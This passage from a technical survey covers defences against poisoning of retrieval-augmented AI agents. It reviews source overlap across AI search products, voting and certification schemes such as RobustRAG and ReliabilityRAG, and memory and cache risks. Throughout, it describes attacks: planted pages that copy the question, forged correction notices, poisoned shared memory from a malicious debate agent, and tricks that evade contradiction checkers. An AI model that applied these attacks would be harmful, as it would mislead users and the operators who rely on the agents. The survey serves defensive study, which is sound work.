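The third row comes from *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025), which tested Google's ordinary search and five AI search systems with 4,706 queries. AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its results, shared only 18 per cent of their pages with their own answers from two months earlier, compared with 45 per cent for ordinary Google results. When a product's own sources change that much, a low overlap between two products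 is weak evidence that their indices differ. However, Tannenbaum found a product's citations far more stable from one day to the next, at 0.33, so time accounts for only part of the difference between products.

The rest can arise at several points between the index and the citation. OpenAI explains that ChatGPT rewrites a question into narrower queries before sending them to a search partner. Two products can therefore send different queries to the same index. They can also use results from different depths in the ranking. Kirsten and colleagues found that 53 per cent of the sites behind AI Overviews were missing from Google's top ten results, and 27 per cent were missing even from its top hundred. Finally, the model cites only some of the pages it reads. Tannenbaum had no access to the pages that were retrieved but not cited, and a false page among them could still influence an answer.

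Even products with separate indices aren't fully independent, because the indices cover the same public web. A false page, such as Thomas Germain's hot-dog ranking, is available to every crawler once it is published. Separate indices rank pages and remove spam by different rules, so a false page may do well in one and badly in another, but they don't give an agent separate observations of the world. Two products can also cite different copies of the same news story, which an audit that compares web addresses will count as different sources.

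The answers are more alike than the citations. Kirsten and colleagues broke each response into the topics it covered and found that AI systems shared 60 to 68 per cent of topics with ordinary Google results. In *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2026) sent 500 queries in English and Chinese to Google and to Baidu, a Chinese search engine. Across the whole set, the sites cited by Baidu and Google in Chinese had an overlap of 0.032. Yet answers to the same question had a median similarity in meaning of between 0.70 and 0.81, out of a maximum of 1, for the three pairs of settings they compared. Li and colleagues caution that they measured site overlap over the whole set but similarity question by question, so the two figures can't show that any particular pair of similar answers had different sources. Answers may also be similar because they are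 correct.

A defender needs to know how often two products make the same mistake, which is the correlation $\rho$ in the effective-number formula. Jaccard overlap doesn't measure this, because two products that share no citations could still have a high $\rho$ if their pages all derive from one false report. A more direct test, modeled on Iyer's invented word, would be to publish a harmless made-up fact and record which products repeat it and how soon.

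### Popular sites and obscure questions

Even when overlap is low on average, every product can still use a few of the same sites. Allaham and Diakopoulos measured concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 when every site receives the same number of citations and approaches 1 when a few sites receive nearly all of them. The index was 0.68 for the four products combined. The 25 most-cited sites received 23.8 per cent of all citations, and Wikipedia alone received about 3.6 per cent. An error on one of these sites is more likely than most to reach several products. The products cited 59 per cent of sites only once.

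Some of those pages may contain no observations of their own. Of the cited pages that Allaham and Diakopoulos could download, an AI-text detector classed about 16 per cent as machine-written, ranging from 7.3 per cent for ChatGPT to 27.8 per cent for Copilot. The true share may be higher, because the detector missed about 31 per cent of articles in a test on sites known for publishing machine-written text. A machine-written page isn't necessarily wrong, but a model can produce one by rewording other pages. An overlap audit would then count it as a new source, even though its information came from those pages.

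Overlap may also be higher on questions that few pages answer. Chen and colleagues asked 216 questions about which of two brands was better, half about household names (Nike or Adidas) and half about more specialised products (the Aeropress or Chemex coffee makers). For Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, overlap with Google was three to four percentage points higher on the specialised products. GPT-4o's overlap was only slightly higher, at 1.9 per cent compared with 1.3, a difference that could be chance. Overlap between the AI systems was 1.1 points higher. Chen and colleagues attribute this to narrow subjects having fewer relevant sites, so the systems use the same reviews and discussion threads.

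An increase of 1.1 points is slight, and Tannenbaum's questions, which were also about a specialised subject, produced almost no overlap. However, neither study tested very obscure questions. Many people have reviewed coffee makers, and companies that sell AI-visibility software publish a great deal about it. When only three or four pages on the web address a question, every index that has found them will return much the same pages, however it ranks them. An attacker who adds another page then faces little competition in any index, as with Germain's invented contest. An audit of ordinary questions can therefore overstate how much protection separate indices give on the questions that are easiest to poison.

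## Spreading agents across indices and checking between them

An organisation with access to several indices can spread its agents across them, giving each agent one index, or it can have every agent look up each question in all of them and compare the results. Spreading the agents makes it less likely that they all fail together but doesn't change how many fail on average. Comparing results across indices can lower that average.

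### The arithmetic for a thousand agents

Suppose a thousand agents all need the answer to one question. An index fails when it returns a false page that misleads any agent relying on it, and each index fails with probability 0.05. These figures are illustrative.

If all thousand agents use one index, 50 go wrong on average, but in any given case either all of them do or none do. If they are split equally among three indices that fail independently, each agent still has a 0.05 chance of going wrong, so the average stays at 50. The chance that all thousand go wrong drops to $0.05^3 = 0.000125$, or one in 8,000, but the chance that at least some go wrong rises from 0.05 to $1-0.95^3$, or 0.143.

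In the checking design, each agent consults all three indices and accepts an answer that at least two of them support. It goes wrong when exactly two indices fail or all three do:

$$3(0.05)^2(0.95) + (0.05)^3 = 0.007125 + 0.000125 \approx 0.007$$

The average number of misled agents falls from 50 to about 7. But because every agent consults the same three indices, they all go wrong on the same questions, and total failure is 58 times as likely as with spreading.

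Both results assume that the indices fail independently, although they copy the same public web. Suppose instead that 60 per cent of each index's failures come from pages that all three carry. The chance of a shared failure is then $0.6 \times 0.05 = 0.03$. For each index's total to stay at 0.05, its chance $q$ of failing because of its own pages must satisfy $0.03 + 0.97q = 0.05$, which makes $q$ about 0.0206. The majority goes wrong whenever there is a shared failure, and also when there is none but at least two indices fail separately:

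$$0.03 + 0.97\,[3q^2(1-q)+q^3] \approx 0.03 + 0.001 = 0.031$$

| Design | Average number misled | Chance that all go wrong | Chance that any go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One index | 50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Spread over three, independent | 50 | 0.000125 | 0.143 |
| Checked across three, independent | 7 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Spread over three, 60% shared | 50 | 0.030 | 0.089 |
| Checked across three, 60% shared | 31 | 0.031 | 0.031 |

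Sharing pages between indices removes most of the benefit of both designs. Adding more indices that carry the same pages wouldn't restore it, because the failure rate can't fall below 0.03. The juries in Dietrich and List's model face the same kind of limit.

The calculation also assumes that an index either returns the truth or fails, whereas on an obscure question some indices return nothing useful. If only one index has a relevant page, a strict two-out-of-three rule gives no answer even when the page is true, while a rule that ignores indices with no results accepts the page even when it is false. Requiring all three indices to agree would cut wrong answers to one in 8,000 in the independent case. But it would also leave 14 per cent of questions unanswered, nearly all of which a simple majority would have answered correctly.

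Spreading agents across indices is worthwhile when a thousand simultaneous errors do more harm than the same number spread over time, as when all the agents cancel orders with one supplier on the same day. It also produces disagreement, which the organisation can notice if it compares answers from agents on different indices. However, only someone with authority over the agents can assign them to indices, so a company can diversify its own agents but nobody can diversify all the agents on the open web. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework that Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) prepared for the Australian government, separates systems in which one organisation governs every agent from open environments with no central authority.

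### Tests of mixed retrieval

No published study appears to have tested a defence that compares separate web indices while an attacker poisons them. The closest experiments either run two kinds of retriever over one collection of documents or divide a collection by source.

Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, combined two retrievers over 67,941 documents from a question-and-answer site about computer security. One was the usual encoder-based kind, called a vector retriever. The other, BM25, scores documents by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. The combined score was

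$$\text{score} = \alpha v + (1-\alpha) b$$

where $v$ and $b$ are the vector and BM25 scores, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. The attacker planted pairs of documents and tuned their wording to suit the vector retriever. Both documents in a pair reached the top five in 19 of 50 attempts against that retriever alone, and in none against the combination, at any of three values of $\alpha$. The tuning had brought the documents closer to the question in the encoder's terms without giving them enough of its actual words.

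When the attacker tuned the pair of documents for both retrievers, the mixed system retrieved the pair in all 25 attempts. Thornton reports a success rate of only 20 to 44 per cent for this attack, because success also required the documents to stay out of the results for harmless questions. The original attack on the vector retriever got its documents retrieved 38 per cent of the time but met this stricter standard only 6 per cent of the time. The adaptive attack on the mixture did better on both measures, but it was tested on a smaller collection of 2,000 documents, so the comparison doesn't show that mixing makes retrieval less safe. On a sample of Wikipedia articles, the planted pairs reached the top five results every time, with or without mixing.

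Planted documents that copy the user's question can also defeat a mix of retrievers. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) merged the rankings of BM25 and an older method of comparing meanings. They planted five documents per question, each containing the full question followed by other text. At least one reached the top ten for all 300 scientific questions and for 91 per cent of 323 medical ones. On the medical questions, the merged ranking did worse than either method alone (88 and 82 per cent), because a document can enter a merged list by ranking high in just one of the originals. They measured only what the system retrieved, not what a model would have answered. Still, PoisonedRAG's planted texts also begin with a copy of the question, so mixing retrievers is unlikely to keep them out.

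Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024) came closer to checking across indices in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*. Their system retrieves documents from each source separately, uses a model to produce an answer from each set, and takes a vote among the answers. In one test they simulated nine sources, some right 90 per cent of the time and the rest only 10 per cent. Giving each source an equal vote worked until more than four of the nine were unreliable.

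Hwang and colleagues then weighted the votes by an estimate of each source's reliability. The system starts with equal weights and takes votes on a set of test questions. It raises the weight of sources that agreed with the winning answers, then repeats until the weights settle. In one example, about the return date of a television series, three of six sources had no answer, two unreliable sources gave the wrong year and one reliable source gave the right year. The equal vote chose the wrong year, while the weighted vote chose the right one.

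The simulation gave each source its own chance of being right, so it didn't cover the case where every source carries the same false page. The weights could make that problem worse because they reward agreement, so sources that copy from one another would raise each other's scores. Hwang and colleagues also warn that a reliable source might suddenly publish a lot of false material, for example after someone hacks its account, and would keep its high weight until the next update.

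### What a checking agent needs to read

Agents can also check one another's work, but a capable checker helps little if it sees only another agent's conclusion. Wang and Mannby (2026) tested this in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, using two-option questions about invented stories so the models could not know the answers from training. An attacker tried to talk a worker agent into the wrong answer. The worker then reported its conclusion to a third agent, the aggregator, which gave the final answer.

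In Wang and Mannby's tests, five aggregators from three companies made no errors in 780 cases when the worker was honest. When the worker had faced the attacker, each aggregator was wrong 95 to 98 per cent of the time. The attacker fooled the worker 757 times, and the aggregator repeated the error in 751 of those cases. When the aggregators were also given the original record, they again made no errors in 780 cases, although the workers were still fooled. The high error rate isn't surprising, because an aggregator with only one report about an invented story has nothing to compare it with. But the result shows that using a stronger model at the top of a chain can't make up for missing evidence.

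The record in that experiment was genuine. In another experiment, Wang and Mannby placed forged files beside the genuine record in a folder and had commercial coding agents search it. Most of the forgeries had two flaws: they were dated before the record they claimed to correct, and they lacked a catalogue line that every genuine file had. In one version, with five forged files among 35, Claude Opus 5 accepted the false claim in one of 180 trials when it searched the folder itself. When a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, searched and reported back to it, Opus accepted the claim in 75. Opus pointed out the missing provenance in all 180 of its own searches, but only 96 of Haiku's reports mentioned it.

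Wang and Mannby then removed both flaws from a forged correction notice. Opus, reading the files itself, accepted the forgery in 175 of 180 trials, and OpenAI's Codex accepted it in all 180. The genuine record was still in the folder, but nothing showed which of the two to believe. Reading the original therefore catches errors introduced after the record was written, but not errors in the record itself. To catch those, a verifier needs a second record with a separate origin. It also can't reject every correction, because it would then repeat mistakes that genuine archives had fixed.

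Simple instructions helped against the flawed forgeries. In a small test with 40 trials per version, the smaller model's errors fell from 15 to 3 when it had to quote the original record, and to 1 when the prompt warned that the files might be unreliable. The difference between the two instructions could be due to chance. A similar warning barely helped the web search agents that Dong and colleagues tested, perhaps because the bad pages in that test had no such obvious flaws.

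Giving more agents the original text also exposes them to any hostile instructions it contains. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) lets only one agent read retrieved documents and gives the others short structured claims.

### Shared caches and shared memory

A cache saves money by storing search results so that later agents needn't repeat the searches, but it can undo the benefit of separate indices. Suppose the thousand agents spread over three indices share a cache that keeps the first answer anyone finds. That answer comes from one index, so it is false with probability 0.05, and every later agent receives it. The chance that all thousand get a false answer rises from one in 8,000 to one in 20, the same as with a single index. The false answer also stays in the cache until the entry expires, even if the search company removes the page sooner. Keeping a separate cache for each index stops one index's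 false answer from reaching every agent, but each cache can still hold answers from removed pages.

Agents that work as a team may also share a memory of past tasks. *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (Ahn and Chang, 2026) shows a way to poison that memory without direct access to it. Three agents debated each question, and one was malicious. On an earlier question, the malicious agent helped the team reach the right answer but added a false "correction" that applied only to a later question. The system saved the whole discussion because the team had succeeded, then retrieved it and gave it to all three agents when the later question arrived.

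On a set of questions about common misconceptions, this attack turned 79.5 per cent of the team's otherwise correct answers into the attacker's answer. When the malicious agent made the same claim directly in the debate, with nothing in memory, it succeeded only 18.1 per cent of the time. The stored record still succeeded 60.2 per cent of the time when the malicious agent was absent from the later debate. A more selective memory system reduced the full attack's success rate to 34.2 per cent, and an auditing agent only partly stopped it. These figures come from a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, and the attack was less successful on questions the agents could work out for themselves. Agents with different search indices would still all have received the same stored record.

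A shared rule book has the same weakness. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) studies a system in which one model directs several military drones and robots using 60 written rules. When the researchers added one false rule, the system retrieved it for 17 of 20 commands.

### Finding the document afterwards

Once someone notices a wrong answer, the operator has to find the document behind it. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for this called RAGForensics, which starts from a user's report of the question and the wrong answer.

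1. It runs the same question through the same retriever and collects the top $K$ texts.
2. A language model judges whether each text leads to the reported answer, using only the text and not its own background knowledge.
3. The tool removes the texts that do and retrieves again, so that texts from further down the ranking take their places.
4. It stops once it has found $K$ harmless texts.

Repeating the search matters because an attacker may have planted more texts than the system retrieves at once. If the tool deleted only the first five, another five could replace them in the results. Zhang and colleagues report that the method worked against three known attacks and two designed to evade it.

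The method depends on someone recognising that an answer is wrong, which is hard when every agent gives the same one. A user could also abuse it by reporting a true answer as false, and a tool that looks for texts supporting the reported answer may then remove true ones. The operator must also have full access to the document collection. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) notes that many systems retrieve from a fixed collection, with known sources and limited write access, but the operator of a web search agent can only block a bad page. Removing or blocking a page leaves behind any cached answers and memories based on it, which the operator can find only if each entry records the documents it came from.

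### Searches, fees and delay

Spreading agents across indices needs no extra searches, though the organisation must deal with several suppliers. Checking every question in three indices triples the number of searches. If all three charged Google's $35 per thousand requests, the extra searches would add $70,000 to the cost of a million questions. An agent can avoid most of the third searches by using the third index only when the first two disagree. In the independent example that happens 9.5 per cent of the time, so the agent reaches the same verdicts as it would by searching all three, with about 2.1 searches per question. Real indices would disagree more often, because they also return different uncorrupted pages.

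The model must then read what each search returns. In Hwang and colleagues' simulation, voting over ten sources took ten model calls and cost about a tenth of a cent per question. With a thousand sources it cost 9.6 cents, but accuracy rose only from 74 to 78 per cent. Voting over only the four most reliable sources that had an answer kept accuracy at 77 per cent with fewer than nine calls. A checker that searches the original files itself costs more, at 27 to 28 cents per trial in Wang and Mannby's experiments.

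Searches can run at the same time, so an agent that queries several indices waits only as long as the slowest one takes. Further checks by a model take longer. *TRIS* (Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) uses a second encoder to re-examine retrieved passages and then has a language model check them for consistency. Against an attacker who knew the design, adding the consistency check reduced the attack success rate from 32 to 15 per cent but added about 16 to 19 seconds per question.

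## Answering from passages in isolation and combining the answers

Comparing several indices requires several searches. A system can make a similar comparison within one set of results by having the model answer from each passage separately and then combining the answers. In an ordinary RAG system, the model reads all the passages together, so one hostile passage can affect how it treats the others, for instance with a claim that they are out of date. When the model reads each passage alone, a bad passage can affect only the answer drawn from it.

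Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced RobustRAG in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. It was the first defence of this kind with a mathematical guarantee, and it works in four steps.

1. **Retrieve.** The system takes the top $k$ passages, usually ten.
2. **Isolate.** It splits them into groups of neighbouring search results. Most of the tests put one passage in each group.
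3. **Answer.** The model answers the question from each group alone, or replies "I don't know" if the group doesn't help.
4. **Combine.** The system merges the separate answers into one.

### Combining answers that use different words

Combining the answers is easy for multiple-choice questions, because the model replies with a letter and the system can count votes. With free text, a program that counts identical replies would treat "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" as different answers. Xiang and colleagues propose two solutions.

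Their keyword method extracts the informative words and phrases from each reply and counts how many replies contain each one, so both of those replies add to the count for "Everest". A word counts only once per reply, so a hostile passage gains nothing by repetition. The system keeps words that appear in at least three replies or a fifth of the replies that gave an answer, whichever is fewer. It then gives the model the question and the remaining words in alphabetical order, without any passages, and the model writes the final answer. The method can't match answers that have no words in common, so "Sagarmatha", the Nepali name for Everest, would get a separate count.

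The other method builds a single answer one word at a time. For each group, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the question, that group's passages and the answer so far. The system adds up each word's probabilities across the groups and chooses the word with the highest total. Differences in wording matter less here because the model continues the same partial sentence for every group. After "The highest mountain is", it can give "Mount" a high probability for every group, even if it would have worded their separate answers differently.

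No probability exceeds 1, so a hostile passage can add at most 1 to any word's total. If eight honest passages each give "Everest" a probability of 0.9, its total is 7.2, and one hostile passage can't bring "Fuji" close to that. For long answers, the top word must also lead the second by a minimum margin. Otherwise, the system uses the word the model would have chosen with no passages, which an attacker can't influence. This method needs the model's internal probabilities, which are awkward to get from commercial services. Xiang and colleagues didn't run it on GPT-3.5 because every word would have required a separate call for each passage.

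### The vote certificate

A certificate is a proof that an answer stays correct whatever an attacker writes in up to a stated number of passages. The simplest one applies to a vote. Suppose the top answer has $n_1$ votes, the runner-up has $n_2$, and an attacker can rewrite $k'$ of the passages. The attacker does most damage by taking passages that supported the top answer and making them support the runner-up. Each change removes a vote from one side and adds a vote to the other, so the lead shrinks by two. The top answer survives if

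$$n_1 - k' > n_2 + k', \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad k' < \frac{n_1-n_2}{2}$$

No other answer can overtake it either, because all the others start with at most $n_2$ votes.

Suppose that of ten passages, seven support the correct answer, one supports a rival and two give no answer. If an attacker rewrites two of the seven to support the rival, the correct answer still wins by five votes to three. Rewriting three produces a tie at four votes each, so the certificate covers at most two corrupted passages.

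The main certificate in Xiang and colleagues' paper concerns a weaker attacker, who can add passages but not rewrite existing ones. Adding $k'$ passages pushes the $k'$ lowest-ranked ones out of the top ten, and the attacker can't remove any others. The correct answer is then safe if it leads by more than $k'$ votes among the original passages that remain. In the same example, suppose the attacker adds three passages, and the three they push out are the two that gave no answer and one that was correct. The correct answer leads six to one among the other seven, so the three added passages can't overturn it.

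The keyword method needs a longer proof. Whatever the attacker does, words with high enough counts are kept and words with very low counts are dropped, but the attacker can control which of the words in between are kept. The researchers therefore run the model on every combination of those in-between words and certify the question only if every resulting answer is correct. This requires clean passages and the correct answer, so researchers can calculate certified accuracy on a test set, but a working system can't give a user this certificate along with an answer.

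### Accuracy and cost

The table gives accuracy in per cent for the keyword method with ten passages. RealtimeQA contains questions about recent news. "Certified" is the share of questions on which no single added passage could produce a wrong answer. In the poisoned columns, one passage repeated a falsehood ten times.

| Model and question set | Clean, undefended | Clean, defended | Certified | Poisoned, undefended | Poisoned, defended |
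|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, RealtimeQA | 69 | 71 | 38 | 16 | 72 |
| Llama 2, RealtimeQA | 61 | 64 | 34 | 9 | 64 |
| Llama 2, Natural Questions | 57 | 56 | 31 | 33 | 55 |
| GPT-3.5, RealtimeQA | 65 | 56 | 38 | 52 | 52 |
| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | 59 | 54 | 37 | 52 | 53 |

Measured accuracy under attack is much higher than certified accuracy because the certificate allows for the worst passage anyone could write. The true accuracy against a skilled attacker lies between the two. Certified accuracy was much higher on multiple-choice questions, at about 70 per cent for all three models. Mistral's certified accuracy on RealtimeQA fell from 38 to 28 per cent when the attacker could rewrite a passage instead of adding one.

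The defence made the two small models much more accurate under attack but barely improved GPT-3.5's accuracy. It cut the share of RealtimeQA questions on which GPT-3.5 gave the attacker's answer from 32 to 5 per cent, but the model made other errors instead.

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025), a later paper that shares three authors with RobustRAG, found larger losses on clean questions when it tested the keyword method on Mistral-7B, Llama 3.2 and GPT-4o-mini. The method lowered accuracy on Natural Questions by 6 to 10 percentage points. It lowered scores on short biographies, which an automated judge graded out of 100, by 14 to 20 points, because a list of keywords can't hold everything that belongs in a biography. Larger groups of passages reduce the loss. With the next-word method on RealtimeQA, putting three passages in each group instead of one eliminated a seven-point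 drop in Mistral's clean accuracy. But ten passages then make only four groups, so one bad passage can spoil a quarter of the votes.

With ten passages, the keyword method makes eleven model calls instead of one. Each of the first ten calls covers only one passage, so the total time rises less than elevenfold. Xiang and colleagues measured slowdowns of 1.16 to 3.65 times across both methods.

### Using search rank and contradictions

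In ReliabilityRAG, a defence that Shen and colleagues propose, the model first answers from each passage alone, and the system discards passages that produced "I don't know". A small language model then checks every pair of answers for a contradiction. The system keeps the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other, and if several sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked passages. For example, if passages 1, 2 and 3 are consistent, and so are 1, 2 and 5, it keeps 1, 2 and 3. The model then reads the chosen passages together and writes the final answer.

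ReliabilityRAG loses little quality on clean questions because the model returns to the original text at the end. GPT-4o-mini's biographies scored 80 with ReliabilityRAG, 81 with no defence and 61 with RobustRAG's keywords. When the top-ranked passage contained a hostile instruction, accuracy on Natural Questions was 60 per cent with ReliabilityRAG and 31 per cent without it. The defence increased the time for a query on Mistral from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds.

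Shen and colleagues prove that the chosen set is very likely to be clean if at most a fifth of the passages are corrupt, the contradiction checker's error rates stay within certain limits, and there are many passages. With a perfect checker, the corrupt share can rise to just under half. They also simulated smaller sets with an imperfect checker and found that, with ten passages, the method rarely failed until about three were corrupt.

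An attacker can try to exploit the checker's errors. If the correct answer is A, the checker seldom detects a contradiction when a hostile passage leads the model to reply "A or B". In a version of the defence for fifty passages, this trick got a top-ranked hostile page into the final set 72 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for an ordinary attack. Accuracy didn't fall, because the model usually chose the answer that the other passages supported.

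Using rank is more debatable. Xiang and colleagues avoid relying on rank or dates because attackers can manipulate both. Shen and colleagues argue that search engines have spent two decades fighting manipulation, so reaching the top is much harder than appearing further down. That is plausible for popular questions, but Thomas Germain's page about his invented contest had almost no competition. Text planted in a private database can also rank high just by copying the question, as in PoisonedRAG.

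The version for fifty passages depends on rank even more. It draws twenty random pairs of passages, giving each rank 0.9 times the weight of the one above, and looks for agreement among the answers from those pairs. A hostile page in first place has about a tenth of the total weight. By Shen and colleagues' formula, the probability that at least half the pairs contain no hostile page is then at least 98 per cent. That minimum falls to about 60 per cent if hostile pages hold the top two places, and to 3 per cent if they hold the top three, which makes the guarantee almost worthless. The real chances are higher than these minimums.

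### Choosing passages by their position in a numerical space

Two defences from the summer of 2026 avoid generating a separate answer for each passage. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses an encoder to turn each passage into a list of numbers and compares passages with one another by their lists, much as a retriever compares them with the question. The system forms every combination of three passages, finds the tightest cluster that contains more than half of the combinations, and picks the combination at its centre. It then averages the lists for those three passages, giving more weight to the ones closest to the question, and the model answers from the average.

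In Tan and colleagues' tests with Mistral-7B, eight passages and a poisoning rate of 20 per cent, this method cut PoisonedRAG's success on Natural Questions from 46 to 1 per cent. Accuracy under attack rose from 26 to 62 per cent, and accuracy without an attack barely changed. With Vicuna-7B, accuracy without an attack dropped from 67 to 53 per cent. They also tested GPT-5-mini, which is newer than the models used in other work on this approach. The attack succeeded on 0 to 9 per cent of questions, depending on the question set.

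The guarantee requires more than half of the combinations to contain no poisoned passage. Eight passages give 56 combinations of three, of which 35 are clean if one passage is poisoned but only 20 if two are. The proof therefore covers one poisoned passage in eight, whereas an ordinary vote among eight can tolerate three if the other passages all agree. A poisoning rate of 20 per cent would be 1.6 passages in eight, so some of the tests may fall outside the guarantee.

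The guarantee also covers only the averaged numbers, not the answer. It limits the angle by which an attack can shift them. For Vicuna-7B under PoisonedRAG on the MS-MARCO question set, that limit averaged 1.91 radians, or 109 degrees. Two lists of numbers at 90 degrees already have nothing in common by this measure, so a limit of 109 degrees rules out very little. The low attack success rates are better evidence that the method works than the proof is.

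*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model to screen passages. This model processes the question alone and then with each passage, and the system records how each passage changes the model's internal numbers. The system subtracts the average change, which mostly reflects the shared topic, and then finds a central point that a minority of outliers can't move far. It discards passages that lie far from this point or from their nearest neighbours. The main model then reads the remaining passages together, at most half of the original set (rounded up).

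The proof assumes that fewer than half the passages are poisoned and that every poisoned passage changes the internal numbers in a clearly different way from every honest one. Quan and colleagues say this won't hold for every false document. They report that attacks rarely succeeded with three model families, even when the attackers knew the method but had no access to the second model. However, that model can be any openly available one, so an attacker could test a page against likely candidates.

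A true passage can also be an outlier. If nine pages still name a company's former chief executive and one names the replacement appointed yesterday, a simple vote or a filter that favours the majority may reject the only current page.

| Defence | Corruption the proof allows among ten passages | Processing for ten passages |
|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG, keywords | Depends on each question's lead | 10 short answers, 1 final answer |
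| ReliabilityRAG | 2, or 4 with a perfect checker | 10 short answers, up to 45 contradiction checks, 1 final answer |
| PRA-RAG | 1, with combinations of three | 10 encodings, 120 combinations, 1 final answer |
| RAGSentinel | 4, if poisoned passages are clearly different | 11 runs of a second model, 1 final answer |

ReliabilityRAG's limit of two comes from a proof about large numbers of passages, so it is only a guide for ten. In Tan and colleagues' tests, PRA-RAG took about 6 seconds per question, compared with 26 or 27 for RobustRAG, because its processing is lighter. Xiang and colleagues measured far shorter times for RobustRAG, so Tan and colleagues' figures are more useful for comparing the two methods than for estimating the delay in a real system.

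### When an attacker adds more passages

All these guarantees assume a limit on the number of corrupted passages, but an attacker can publish as many pages as the search system will accept. If PoisonedRAG's five planted texts all reach the top ten results, they make up half of them, and RobustRAG's certified accuracy falls to zero. Xiang and colleagues mostly tested one bad passage in ten, arguing that an attacker is unlikely to control many top results from a trusted search engine. That assumption is least safe for obscure questions.

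Honest passages are also less of a majority than their number suggests, because many don't answer the question. Shen and colleagues found that only 19 to 31 per cent of the passages Google returned for their test questions contained the correct answer word for word. Others may have expressed it differently, but this suggests that perhaps two or three passages in ten support the correct answer. If no passage supports a rival answer, the correct one still wins the vote after an attacker rewrites one of three supporting passages, but only ties if there were two.

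To test attacks on several passages at once, Shen and colleagues replaced the unhelpful passages with GPT-4o's rewordings of helpful ones. With four of ten passages hostile, ReliabilityRAG was right about 52 per cent of the time on RealtimeQA, and RobustRAG about 26 per cent. Replacing the passages is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of the number of hostile ones, but it meant that many of the honest votes came from reworded copies. Both defences counted these copies in full, and an attacker can reword a false page just as easily.

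A certificate can also apply to a wrong answer. If seven passages repeat one newspaper's error and one gives the correct answer, the error would still lead five to three after two of the seven were replaced with accurate reports. Agents that use the same defence on the same ten passages will usually fail together once the number of bad passages exceeds the defence's limit.

### One vote for each origin

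A system could reduce the effect of copies by grouping passages by origin before the vote, so that all the passages from one origin produce one answer and count as one vote. RobustRAG allows groups of any size, but it forms them from neighbouring search results, so copies of one report can end up in several groups and count as several votes. With grouping by origin, the certificate would have the same form, but $n_1$ and $n_2$ would count the origins behind each answer and $k'$ would count the origins an attacker controls.

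Suppose an agent needs to know whether a factory has closed. Six of its ten passages say yes, and all six repeat one planted press release. Of the four that say no, two repeat a news agency's visit to the site, one cites the owner's accounts and one comes from the local council. The false answer wins six to four if the agent counts passages, but the true answer wins three to one if it counts each origin once. An attacker who also corrupted one of the three honest origins would produce a tie.

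The system must group a longer list of results by origin and then choose among the origins to fill the ten places. Otherwise, copies of the press release could fill all ten and leave the honest reports out of the vote. The system also needs a reliable way to identify origins, and Bara's proof shows that the reports' content can't always provide one. Hwang and colleagues' system partly achieves the same effect by giving each source one vote, but two sources can still repeat one press release. An attacker might also try to get two honest reports grouped together, for example with a page that copies from both and makes them appear related.

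Counting votes by origin also reduces the votes for true claims. When seven newspapers carry one agency's accurate report, they count as one vote, and a single false page with a separate origin is enough to tie the result. The system must then search further or decline to answer, although counting passages would have given the right answer immediately.

### Questions that need several passages

Isolation creates a different problem when no single passage contains the answer. Suppose a user asks where the director of a certain film was born. One passage names the director, and another gives her birthplace without mentioning the film. The model can't answer from either one alone, so it answers "I don't know" for both, and neither counts toward the final answer. ReliabilityRAG lets the model read several passages together at the end, but only after discarding the ones that produced "I don't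 know".

Tan and colleagues' tests include HotpotQA, a set of questions written to require more than one passage, but they don't show this problem clearly. With Vicuna-7B, RobustRAG's keyword method cut clean accuracy on HotpotQA from 55 to 44 per cent. Accuracy fell further on the two sets that mostly need only one passage, by 19 points on Natural Questions and 14 on MS-MARCO. With Mistral-7B, the method scored 57 per cent on HotpotQA, compared with 55 for the undefended system. The models may have answered some of these questions from a single passage or from their training.

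Larger groups help only if the necessary passages are in the same group. Xiang and colleagues suggest, as future work, splitting a complex question into simpler ones and applying the defence to each. The system would first find out who directed the film, then search for her birthplace. Each extra step adds searches and model calls, and a wrong answer at the first step means the next search is about the wrong person. If each of two steps is right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, both are right only 81 per cent of the time.

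## Filtering and cross-checking passages that are read together

When a model reads passages together to combine their facts, a defence has to remove or discount the bad ones. Some systems do this by comparing passages, some by controlling which agent may read the original text, and some by having several models vote.

### Comparing passages with each other and with the model's knowledge

TrustRAG first groups retrieved passages with similar encodings. Texts that an attacker writes for one question tend to resemble each other, so the system uses the groups to filter out suspected planted passages. A language model then compares the remaining passages with each other and with what it learned in training, and resolves the conflicts. AstuteRAG skips the grouping and has the model reconcile the passages with its own knowledge before it answers. Both need at least one model call besides the one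 that writes the answer.

Grouping can miss a single planted text because there is no similar text beside it. Mohanty and colleagues add that attackers write these texts to resemble the question, which makes them resemble genuine passages about it too. However, honest newspapers' reprints of one agency's report would form a tight group.

Comparing passages with what the model learned in training adds a source that the attacker didn't write, so it can overturn a false claim even when every passage repeats it. However, agents often search for facts that the model didn't learn. For a recent event, the model may have no answer to compare, or an outdated one that counts against the true passage.

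### Attacks that need only one document

*DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) is the most direct test of both defences. It studies attackers who can plant just one short document per question. Its own attack plants a document that names the correct answer and gives an invented reason for rejecting it. The paper also tests AuthChain, which supports a false answer with invented expert citations, and CorruptRAG, which presents a false answer as an update. The system retrieved five passages, and the tests used only questions that it had answered correctly before the attack.

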